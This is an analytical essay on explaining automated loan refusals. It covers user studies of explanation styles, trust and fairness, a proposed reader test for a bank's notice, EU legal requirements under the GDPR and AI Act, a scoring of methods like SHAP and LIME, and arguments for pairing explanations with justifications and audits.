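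Not everyone who sees a rule objects to it. One participant understood why an insurer would deny a young man its cheapest price, since young men have more accidents. Researchers also need to ask why people find an explanation useful. In one scenario from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, a bank tells a woman that it would have refused her even a much smaller loan because she is 57. The survey asked whether that message was more useful than one without the reason. Choosing that message doesn't show whether someone found it useful as advice or as evidence of age discrimination.

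### Judging the decision fair

Binns and colleagues also tested whether the style of an explanation affects how fair a decision seems. They compared four styles: how much each feature counted, how much each would have had to change to alter the decision, the most similar past case, and statistics about the person's demographic group. In the first online study, 325 people each judged 12 cases, seeing either the same style of explanation throughout or no explanation. With two exceptions, the differences between styles were not significant.

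In the second study, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person. This time the style mattered. Explanations based on a similar past case did worst, especially compared with those that stated what would have had to change. The first study is closer to the situation of a refused applicant, who normally gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with. That study gives banks little reason to expect that changing the style alone will make a refusal seem fairer.

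Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 online participants that a bank had refused Kim, an invented applicant, a loan for either a house or a holiday. The researchers also varied whether the bank explained the result, whether an employee checked cases in which the system was unsure, and whether Kim could contest the decision.

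| What the bank offered | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|
| An explanation with each factor's weight and counterfactuals | The information seemed much fairer |
| An employee who checked uncertain cases | No detectable effect on the perceived fairness of the procedure |
| A way to contest the decision | The procedure seemed fairer, whether Kim could object with new information or ask a different person to decide |

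Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness ratings more strongly than ratings of the information did. If a bank wants people to see its process as fair, a way to appeal probably matters more than a promise of human oversight. But even with an appeal, participants on average did not think Kim had a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a say was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the right to object and −0.65 with a new decision-maker. Participants only read about the appeal, and using one might have raised or lowered their ratings.

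In an exploratory analysis, Yurrita and colleagues found that explanations made the most difference to people who knew little about AI. However, 23 of the 134 participants who received an explanation warned that more information could make understanding harder.

A bank should not aim for the highest possible fairness rating, because a vague explanation of an unfair rule could raise the rating by hiding the problem, when a good explanation ought to lower it.

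### Trust without a reason

The nutrition app also shows how easily an explanation can gain trust. Eiband and colleagues asked participants to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad but would eat it if it made enough difference to her diet. The app recommended a salad for lunch.

| Explanation | Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
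| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

All the participants had a background in IT, and results about lunch may not apply to loans. The researchers call for larger studies and advise comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of the content may come just from seeing the word "because".

Other experiments found no such effect. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI system when it came with a bogus explanation. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised self-reported trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate system. Empty explanations can therefore produce trust, but a bank cannot rely on this, and an applicant it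 has just refused has more reason to be suspicious than someone planning lunch.

A general question about trust cannot show whether the trust is justified, so researchers have to compare how much readers trust correct and incorrect decisions. If readers trust both equally, the explanation has not helped them judge the decisions, however high their trust ratings are.

### Appealing and acting

The fairness studies used decisions about invented people, so participants could not appeal. The studies therefore show what readers think of an appeal, but not whether they would make one.

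In interviews by Binns and colleagues, one participant approved of a refusal that included how much more income the applicant would have needed, saying it was right to "reject him, but give him alternatives". If other readers react the same way, advice about savings could persuade an applicant to accept a refusal caused by somebody else's missed payment. One comment is not enough to establish this, but a bank could easily test it by adding the advice to half of its trial letters.

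Incomplete explanations can also lead people to take steps that don't change the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives the example of someone who is refused a benefit for three reasons but told only one. She may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. The paper recommends giving people every reason, or at least telling them that there are more. The better loan notice avoids this problem because correcting the one entry it names would have been enough to change the result.

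The reader study in that paper used language models as readers. This costs little and may reveal that a letter's advice doesn't follow from its reasons, but it cannot show whether a worried person would open the letter or fill in the form.

Yurrita interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them about contesting decisions by public authorities' AI systems. They wanted someone to help them make sense of the decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible. The phone number and the offer to work with a debt adviser in the better notice address the first two needs, though the interviews do not show how many people would use them.

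### Can online participants stand in for refused applicants?

Tests with online participants probably make letters look clearer than they are to refused applicants. Online participants are paid to read, and researchers exclude those who fail attention checks. Xuan and colleagues admitted only people with desktop computers and good records on earlier tasks. Yurrita and colleagues' participants were all highly proficient in English, and 60 per cent had a university degree. An applicant who struggles with numbers and reads the letter on a phone will probably understand less.

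A real applicant, however, knows her own history and has a reason to read the letter closely, so she may spot a false entry that a study volunteer would miss.

Study findings about people's opinions are harder to apply to real decisions than findings about their understanding. People tend to rate a decision as fairer when it favours them, and Yurrita and colleagues used an invented applicant partly to reduce this effect. This makes the conditions easier to compare but removes the disappointment that a real refusal causes. Experience of the type of decision also matters, and only a quarter of the participants in the larger online study by Binns and colleagues had ever applied for a loan.

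*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) shows why researchers cannot rely on volunteers to imagine themselves in the applicant's place. It compared people who claimed welfare benefits with people who did not. Claimants were up to 9 points less willing to let AI make decisions about benefits. They could estimate non-claimants' views without bias, but non-claimants misjudged claimants' views even when they could earn money for accuracy.

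Online studies are therefore most useful for comparing two letters and for finding sentences that people misread. If well-paid, attentive readers misunderstand a sentence, applicants probably will too. Success with these readers is weaker evidence that applicants will understand, and their fairness ratings should not replace those of people a bank has refused.

### A test before release

A bank could test the better notice with 400 people before sending it to anyone. Half should have trouble with everyday calculations, because an average over all readers could hide their difficulties. A short numeracy test can identify them, and a measure of AI knowledge can't replace it. At least half of each group should have been refused credit in the past two years. The bank will have to recruit some participants through debt advisers, libraries and letters, and let people take part on paper or on a phone,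 since an online panel would miss many of those most likely to struggle.

Each volunteer receives a card with the facts about an invented applicant and reads a letter as if it were addressed to them. On half of the cards, the applicant paid every bill, so the missed payment in her file is false. On the other half, she did miss the payment. The cards give volunteers the knowledge a real applicant would have, and using both versions tests whether they can tell a justified complaint from an unjustified one.

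Half of the people with each card read the new notice. The other half read an empty notice that is just as long and polite and offers the same ways to reply, but says only that the bank refused the loan "because the application did not meet our system's criteria". This comparison follows the advice of Eiband and colleagues to separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any reason at all. A bank that already uses another letter should add 200 people to test whether the new notice improves on it.

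Each notice then has 200 readers, of whom 100 have low numeracy. Each card goes to 100 of the 200 readers. The pass marks apply to the new notice.

| Task | Correct response | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How well do you understand why the bank refused the loan?" | None | None | The bank can compare confidence with knowledge |
| "What was the main reason?" | The reported missed payment | 87 of 100 in each numeracy group | An applicant who misses this cannot use the rest of the letter |
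| "What would the bank have decided without that entry?" | It would have approved the loan | 87 of 100 in each numeracy group | She needs to know that a correction would change the result |
| "If you save 7,000 euros, will the bank lend to you next year?" | The letter does not promise this | 70 of 100 in each numeracy group | A mistake could cost her a year, but readers find such limits hard to see |
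| "Does anything in the letter contradict your card?" | Yes, if the entry is false; no, if it is true | 87 of 100 with each card | Readers should catch the error without disputing everything |
| "Did the bank reach the right result?" | No, if the entry is false | At most 13 of 100 with the false entry say yes | More would suggest unjustified trust |
| Deal with the letter, using a reply form or a test phone line, or do nothing | Ask for a correction, if the entry is false | At least 15 more per 100 than with the empty notice | Noticing an error helps only if people act on it |
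| "Was the process fair?" and "Could you have your say?" | None | None | A target would reward letters that hide an unfair rule |

Participants should do the reply task straight after the first rating, before the other questions draw their attention to the false entry. The researcher should record what they do without prompting them.

The pass mark is 87 out of 100 so that, if a letter passes, at least 80 per cent of similar readers would probably answer correctly. If the true share were only 80 per cent, a group of 100 would reach 87 less than 5 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent threshold is a judgement, not a legal standard. Up to 20,000 of every 100,000 people refused could still be confused, so the bank also needs staff who can explain the letter.

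The mark for the question about next year is lower, at 70, because even the best-supported group in the study by Xuan and colleagues recognised an attribution's limits only about two-thirds of the time. Readers should do somewhat better with a letter that states the limit in plain words. The difference of 15 in the reply task is about the smallest that is unlikely to arise by chance between two groups of 100.

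The experiments by Warren and colleagues and by Xuan and colleagues used about 40 to 55 people per condition, which is enough to detect a moderate difference between averages but too few for a reliable pass mark. A larger sample of 400 people would cost $2,440 at the $6.10 that Xuan and colleagues paid each participant, although recruiting people offline would add to the cost.

If the notice fails the test, the bank should ask several of the people who answered wrongly to read it aloud and say what they think each sentence means. It should then rewrite the sentences they misunderstood and repeat the test with new readers, because the first group already knows the answers. Once the notice is in use, the bank can phone a sample of refused applicants and ask the same questions about their own letters. The sample should include some who never replied, because people who found an error but did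 nothing would not appear in the bank's complaint figures.

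## Whether explanation methods meet the legal standard

The bank's test with 400 readers would show whether people understand its notice, but not whether the notice satisfies the law. EU law requires an explanation to be true of the particular decision, to be understandable to the person affected, and to give them enough information to contest the result. The last requirement comes from the Court of Justice's interpretation of the GDPR, and Recital 171 supports the same requirement under the AI Act.

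Sovrano and colleagues examined surveys that cover more than 100 methods for explaining AI systems. According to Górski, such methods mainly serve technical staff who want to understand and improve a model. Lawyers and computer scientists also use the same words differently. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) found that "transparency" had different meanings in explainability research and in the draft AI Act of the time.

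Different areas of law also require different explanations. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from data protection law, product safety and liability law, and fiduciary duties, which bind people who manage the affairs of others. They concluded that existing methods did not fully meet the requirements in any of these areas. The main gaps were in correctness and in estimates of how confident a user can be in an explanation.

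Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber have since reviewed the academic literature meant to connect law and explainability research. They found that it mostly fails to do so, according to a short summary in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). A bank should therefore be wary of a technical paper that recommends a method as "GDPR-compliant", and check which legal duty the researchers meant and how they tested for it.

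### Turning the legal demands into tests

Someone with access to the bank's system can test whether an explanation is true. Every factor it names must have affected the score, and no important factor may be missing. If a loan officer made the decision, the explanation must also match the officer's recorded reasons. The reader test in the previous section checks whether people understand the explanation.

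To test whether an explanation gives people enough information to contest a decision, the bank could plant errors in invented files. One file would contain a false entry, another a miscalculated score, and a third a factor that the bank may not lawfully use. The bank would count how many of the errors readers and debt advisers find from the explanation alone. It should count each kind separately, because an explanation may help people find false entries but be much less helpful for finding unlawful factors.

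Rules are the least familiar of the four kinds of explanation compared in the table. A rule states conditions under which a system gives everyone, or nearly everyone, the same result. In the invented loan case, the bank refuses anyone with at least one missed payment, an income of at most 35,000 euros, savings of at most 4,000 euros and at most four years in the job. The highest score they can reach is 0.5 × 35 + 2 × 4 − 10 × 1 + 4 = 19.5.

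| Explanation | True of this decision? | Understandable? | Enough to contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: "The missed payment took away 10 points" | Yes, if the software calculates it exactly and the letter states the baseline | Usually, if the list is short, but readers may mistake it for advice | Shows how much each entry counted, but not whether a correction would change the result |
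| Counterfactual: "Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan" | Easy to check by entering the changed data | Usually, but readers may mistake it for the main reason | Only for the entries it mentions |
| Rule: the conditions above | Yes, if the bank has checked that it has no exceptions | Only if it has few conditions | Lets her look for people who met the conditions and still got a loan, but hides the weight of each entry |
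| Directly readable model: the full points table | Yes, if the bank really used that model | Yes with a dozen entries, no with hundreds | Lets her recalculate the score and question every weight |

A directly readable model, if it is small, does best on truth and on helping the applicant contest the result. The other three methods can each give a true explanation that still leaves out what the applicant needs. The better notice from the earlier section combines a main reason, a counterfactual and a points table, so each supplies some of what the others leave out.

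None of the four covers everything the law requires, because only the bank's records can show who reported the missed payment and how much a loan officer relied on the score.

### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to compare explanation methods with the AI Act. They selected ten methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys. A legal expert on the team then read the Act's provisions on explanations and decided which properties each provision requires.

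They concluded that an explanation under Article 86 must include every factor that mattered and no others, and must be stable and short. They considered resistance to deliberate manipulation partly required, but not completeness (covering the model's full rationale). They also excluded methods that describe only the whole model, because Article 86 concerns an individual decision.

Each method gets a score for faithfulness, robustness and brevity, and the overall score is the average of the three:

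S = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

The researchers calculate each part by dividing their ratings, which run from 1 to 5, by 5 and taking a weighted average in which a partly required property counts half as much as a required one. SHAP received 5 for both faithfulness ratings, 4 for both robustness ratings and 3 for brevity. Its faithfulness is 1, its robustness is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8, and its brevity is 0.6. The average of the three is 0.8.

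The researchers published the three highest overall scores. The figures for DiCE and LIME follow from the same formula and the published ratings.

| Method | Type | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Attribution | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | Rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules guided by SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
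| DiCE | Counterfactual | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | Attribution | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the information that providers give deployers under Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76). The researchers suggest using SHAP for the underlying evidence and adding counterfactuals or rules for readers who need a simpler explanation.

The order of the methods below SHAP means little, because a one-point difference in a single rating would be enough to change it. The researchers checked that the rankings stayed the same when the legal weights changed by up to 0.2, but they did not report a similar check on the ratings, which are less certain.

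Averaging is a more serious problem, because a false explanation can still score well by being short and stable. Suppose a bank tells everyone "Your income was too low", whatever the real reason. This explanation would get the lowest rating for faithfulness and the highest for everything else, so it would score (0.2 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.73 and rank second, ahead of Anchors. Yet the GDPR requires an explanation to describe the procedure actually applied, so a false one fails however short it is. A better formula would first reject any method below a minimum level of faithfulness and compare only the rest.

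The researchers' reading of Article 86 is also open to dispute. They can defend leaving out completeness because the article requires only the "main elements" of the decision, but the GDPR covers all relevant information about the procedure. If completeness were treated as fully required, SHAP's score would fall to 0.76 but would still be the highest.

Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores do not prove compliance. They judged whether people can follow an explanation only by its brevity, and they did not measure whether anyone could use it to contest a decision. They also left out readable models that make the decision directly, so their ranking cannot help a bank choose between SHAP on a random forest and a simple points table. The ranking does support preferring exact SHAP values to LIME.

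### What legal experts thought of the explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts to judge explanations. They selected academics and practitioners who work on AI and law, collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six people.

In the scenario, a bank used a random forest to predict each customer's risk and granted credit if the risk score was below 0.5. The experts saw explanations from SHAP, DiCE and LORE. LORE gives one rule for the actual decision and another that would lead to a different decision. The second rule might be that the bank approves anyone with no missed payments, an income of at least 30,000 euros, savings of at least 2,000 euros and at least one year in their job.

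The experts answered the questionnaire as if they were the bank's legal adviser. In the interviews, the researchers asked broader questions, such as whether the bank and its customer might have conflicting interests. They also asked whether the experts' legal reasoning changed when the system's prediction was wrong. They broke the answers into small units, grouped these into themes and looked for connections between them, an approach called grounded theory.

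The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and the study could not establish that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help the customer exercise her rights.

The opinions of nine hand-picked experts can't show what most lawyers think, and a court might disagree with all of them. The study also can't fully separate the effect of a method from the effect of its presentation, since a clearer chart or a sentence of context might have changed some opinions. But if specialists in AI and law had trouble understanding the explanations, ordinary bank customers would probably have more trouble.

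The scenario also favoured the bank, because State and colleagues assumed that it gave its explanations voluntarily and did not manipulate them. Real customers cannot be sure of this, and the experts would probably have had greater doubts if they had also considered that a bank might pick the explanation most convenient for itself. The researchers recommend that developers pay more attention to which explanations they choose, what these contain, how they are presented and who receives them. They leave lawyers to work out how much transparency is enough and how far intellectual property can limit it.

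### What standards can settle

No technical standard yet defines an adequate explanation under Article 86, though one could give banks a clearer target. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification that describes objectives and approaches for making AI systems explainable. As a technical specification, it has less authority than a full international standard, and a bank that follows it is not legally presumed to have met its duties in the EU.

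The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the AI Act. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This presumption extends only to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include Article 13 on information for deployers.

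Article 86 is in a different chapter, so even a finished standard could not create the same presumption for a bank's letter to an applicant. A standard could help the bank indirectly if it required providers to supply each feature's contribution with every score, because the bank would then have better material for its letter. A court would still have to decide whether the letter was clear and meaningful.

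### The argument for justification

Górski argues that even a perfect technical explanation would not be enough. A description of how a model reached a score does not show that the decision was justified, and a person who wants to contest the decision needs to know the justification. The argument has five steps:

1. Explanation methods come from the needs of AI developers, who use them to find faults and improve models.
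2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand a decision and protect their interests.
3. The raw output of an explanation method does not give them this, and neither does a statement that the bank used AI.
4. The way someone reaches a decision is different from the reasons that justify it.
5. A person who contests a decision has to challenge its justification, so a right to an explanation must include one.

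The fourth step uses the distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification, which comes from the philosophy of science. A scientist may get an idea from a dream, but has to support it with evidence. Górski applies this distinction to judges, whose decisions may be partly due to intuition or mood. People expect a judgment to state the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe which neurons fired in the judge's brain.

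Górski also compares a credit score to the opinion of an expert witness. A Polish court is not bound by such an opinion and cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. By the same reasoning, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal by pointing to an agency's score.

Some evidence supports the third step. Górski and a colleague showed lawyers passages in which an AI system had marked the text most relevant to its classification, and the lawyers were unsure what to make of them. In another study, tax lawyers found that technical explanations looked nothing like the arguments they normally work with. Both studies concern lawyers, and marked passages differ from a list of reasons for a loan refusal, so they support the general point better than they support any claim about credit letters.

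### An accurate explanation of an unlawful rule

Suppose the bank in the loan case also subtracts 6 points if several of an applicant's contacts on a social network have unpaid debts. Another applicant has the same income, savings and years in her job as the first, but no missed payments. She would have scored 24, but her contacts' debts reduce her score to 18, so the bank refuses the loan.

The bank can explain this refusal in ways that are true and easy to understand. An attribution would show that her contacts' debts took away 6 points. A counterfactual would show that she would have received the loan if her contacts had had no debts. The bank could even publish the whole rule.

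The rule would probably still be unlawful. Article 18(3) of the consumer credit directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's "income and expenses and other financial and economic circumstances". The information must also be necessary and proportionate. Her friends' debts are not her own circumstances, and a bank would struggle to show that it needs to know about them.

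An explanation method cannot detect this problem, because it analyses the model and not the law. Sovrano and colleagues likewise count an explanation as faithful if it correctly shows that a model discriminates. To justify the rule, the bank would have to argue that her contacts' debts are relevant to her ability to repay and that it may lawfully use them. Statistics showing that people with indebted friends default more often would help to show relevance, but would not establish that the information is necessary or proportionate.

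### Does the law already require a justification?

Górski believes the existing right to an explanation should be read this broadly. The consumer credit directive refers to the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic, which Górski takes as a sign that a technical account is not enough. That is true, but explaining a decision's significance and effects is different from showing that it was lawful. A bank can tell an applicant that her score led to the refusal without arguing that it was entitled to use the score that way.

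Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities offer better support. They list several things a controller might explain, including why it considers certain categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. These explanations give reasons for the rule as well as describing it. Górski presents the list as necessary elements of a justification, whereas State and colleagues describe it as good-practice recommendations. On State and colleagues' reading, a bank that leaves out these reasons does not automatically break the law.

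The Court of Justice has not gone as far as Górski either. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it did not require the controller to include a legal defence of its rule in the explanation. An applicant can therefore insist on learning what the bank did, but has a weaker claim to a legal justification in the same letter.

### Why a justification cannot replace an explanation

The argument understates the value of explanations in one respect. In the social network example, the applicant learns about the unlawful factor only because the explanation is accurate. Once she knows that her friends' debts lowered her score by 6 points, she can complain to an authority or ask a lawyer whether the bank may use them. Górski accepts this when discussing age, saying that an explanation that reveals age discrimination gives a person an argument for later legal proceedings.

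A justification without an explanation could hide the same factor. The bank might write that it has a duty to lend responsibly, and that an income of 32,000 euros and savings of 3,000 euros leave little room for unexpected costs. All of this could be true, yet the applicant would never learn that she would have received the loan without the deduction for her contacts. Because how people justify their decisions can differ from how they made them, there is reason to ask for both a justification and an explanation.

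The comparison with judges has the same weakness. People accept that they cannot inspect a judge's brain partly because they have no choice, and partly because a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review. A bank can inspect its scoring rule, and it has an interest in the outcome. It would be strange to let the bank give only the arguments it finds most persuasive when it could also disclose what determined its decision.

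In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed a sentence imposed by a judge who had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a tool whose developer kept its method secret. According to Górski, the courts accepted the lack of an explanation because the decision had a separate rationale. The defendant could read the judge's reasons but could not check how the score was produced.

Górski's claim that "explanation" is a developers' term is also hard to defend in law, because Article 86 and the Court of Justice use the word for something a layperson can understand and use. The criticism applies to a bank that pastes a SHAP chart into its letter, but much less to one that writes "Agency X reported that you missed a payment" and tells the applicant how to dispute it.

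### Giving both together

A bank could add a justification to its explanation without writing a legal opinion for every applicant. When it builds the scoring rule, it could record why it uses each factor, what evidence supports that factor's weight and which legal limits apply. Each letter would then include the justification for the factor that mattered in that decision. In the original loan case, the bank might write: "We count missed payments from the past two years because borrowers who have missed one are more likely to miss payments on a new loan."

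The applicant could now contest the decision by saying that the payment was not hers, that it was more than two years old, or that she missed it only because she was in hospital, so the general pattern is weak evidence about her. The explanation alone would support the first objection, and the justification makes the other two easier to see.

*Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in courts, supports this early preparation. It argues that judiciaries should take technical and organisational measures while they develop a system, so that people can later contest its output. It therefore treats the right to an explanation as a design requirement as well as a procedure that begins with a request. The same reasoning applies to banks, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the purpose of a factor years after the developers have left.

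The justification must also be open to counterarguments. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) recommends explanations built from arguments because legal questions are contestable and depend on values. In the hospital case, the bank would argue that missed payments predict default, and the applicant would reply that her illness was a temporary exception. A reviewer could respond to that exchange more directly than to a list of points.

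Under this approach, a bank whose model uses four factors can justify each of them, but a bank whose model uses 400 would struggle. Many of those factors may be in the model only because they slightly improved its predictions. If nobody at the bank can say why a factor is relevant, the bank will also find it hard to show that using it is necessary and proportionate.

Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the facts of a case and the output of an explanation method, with a layer of logical rules to limit mistakes. Language models can generate convincing but made-up reasons, so it is safer for the bank's staff to approve one justification per factor in advance and have software insert it.

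### What an audit can find

Even together, an explanation and a justification cover only one person. Suppose an auditor compares men and women with the same income, savings and payment record, and finds that the bank refuses 12 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. The loan rule's only other factor is years in the current job, and more of the women than the men changed jobs after having children.

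Each woman learns from an accurate letter that her short time in the job counted against her. The reason looks ordinary, and she cannot tell from the letter that it affects women more often. The auditor, who has all the decisions, can see the pattern. The auditor could also rerun the rule with total years in work instead of years in the current job to check how far the gap shrinks and whether predictions get worse.

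Both checks matter legally because EU rules against sex discrimination in access to services allow a neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If total years in work predict repayment equally well, the bank will find it hard to argue that it needs the current rule. The audit supplies the evidence, but the bank still has to justify the rule.

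The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the need for this wider view. Automated risk assessments contributed to discriminatory treatment of families. Górski describes authorities that relied on the results because a computer had produced them. A family that received a letter about its own file could hardly have known how the system treated thousands of others.

Auditors have limits too. The bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an auditor cannot directly count wrongful refusals in each group. Some lenders also do not record the characteristics the auditor wants to compare. Under Article 74(13) of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can obtain the source code of a high-risk system, but only on a reasoned request and under strict conditions. An applicant cannot force them to investigate.

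An audit also cannot replace the letter to the applicant. If one applicant in 10,000 has somebody else's missed payment on file, the error will barely change the bank's overall figures, but that applicant can spot it as soon as she reads the creditor's name.
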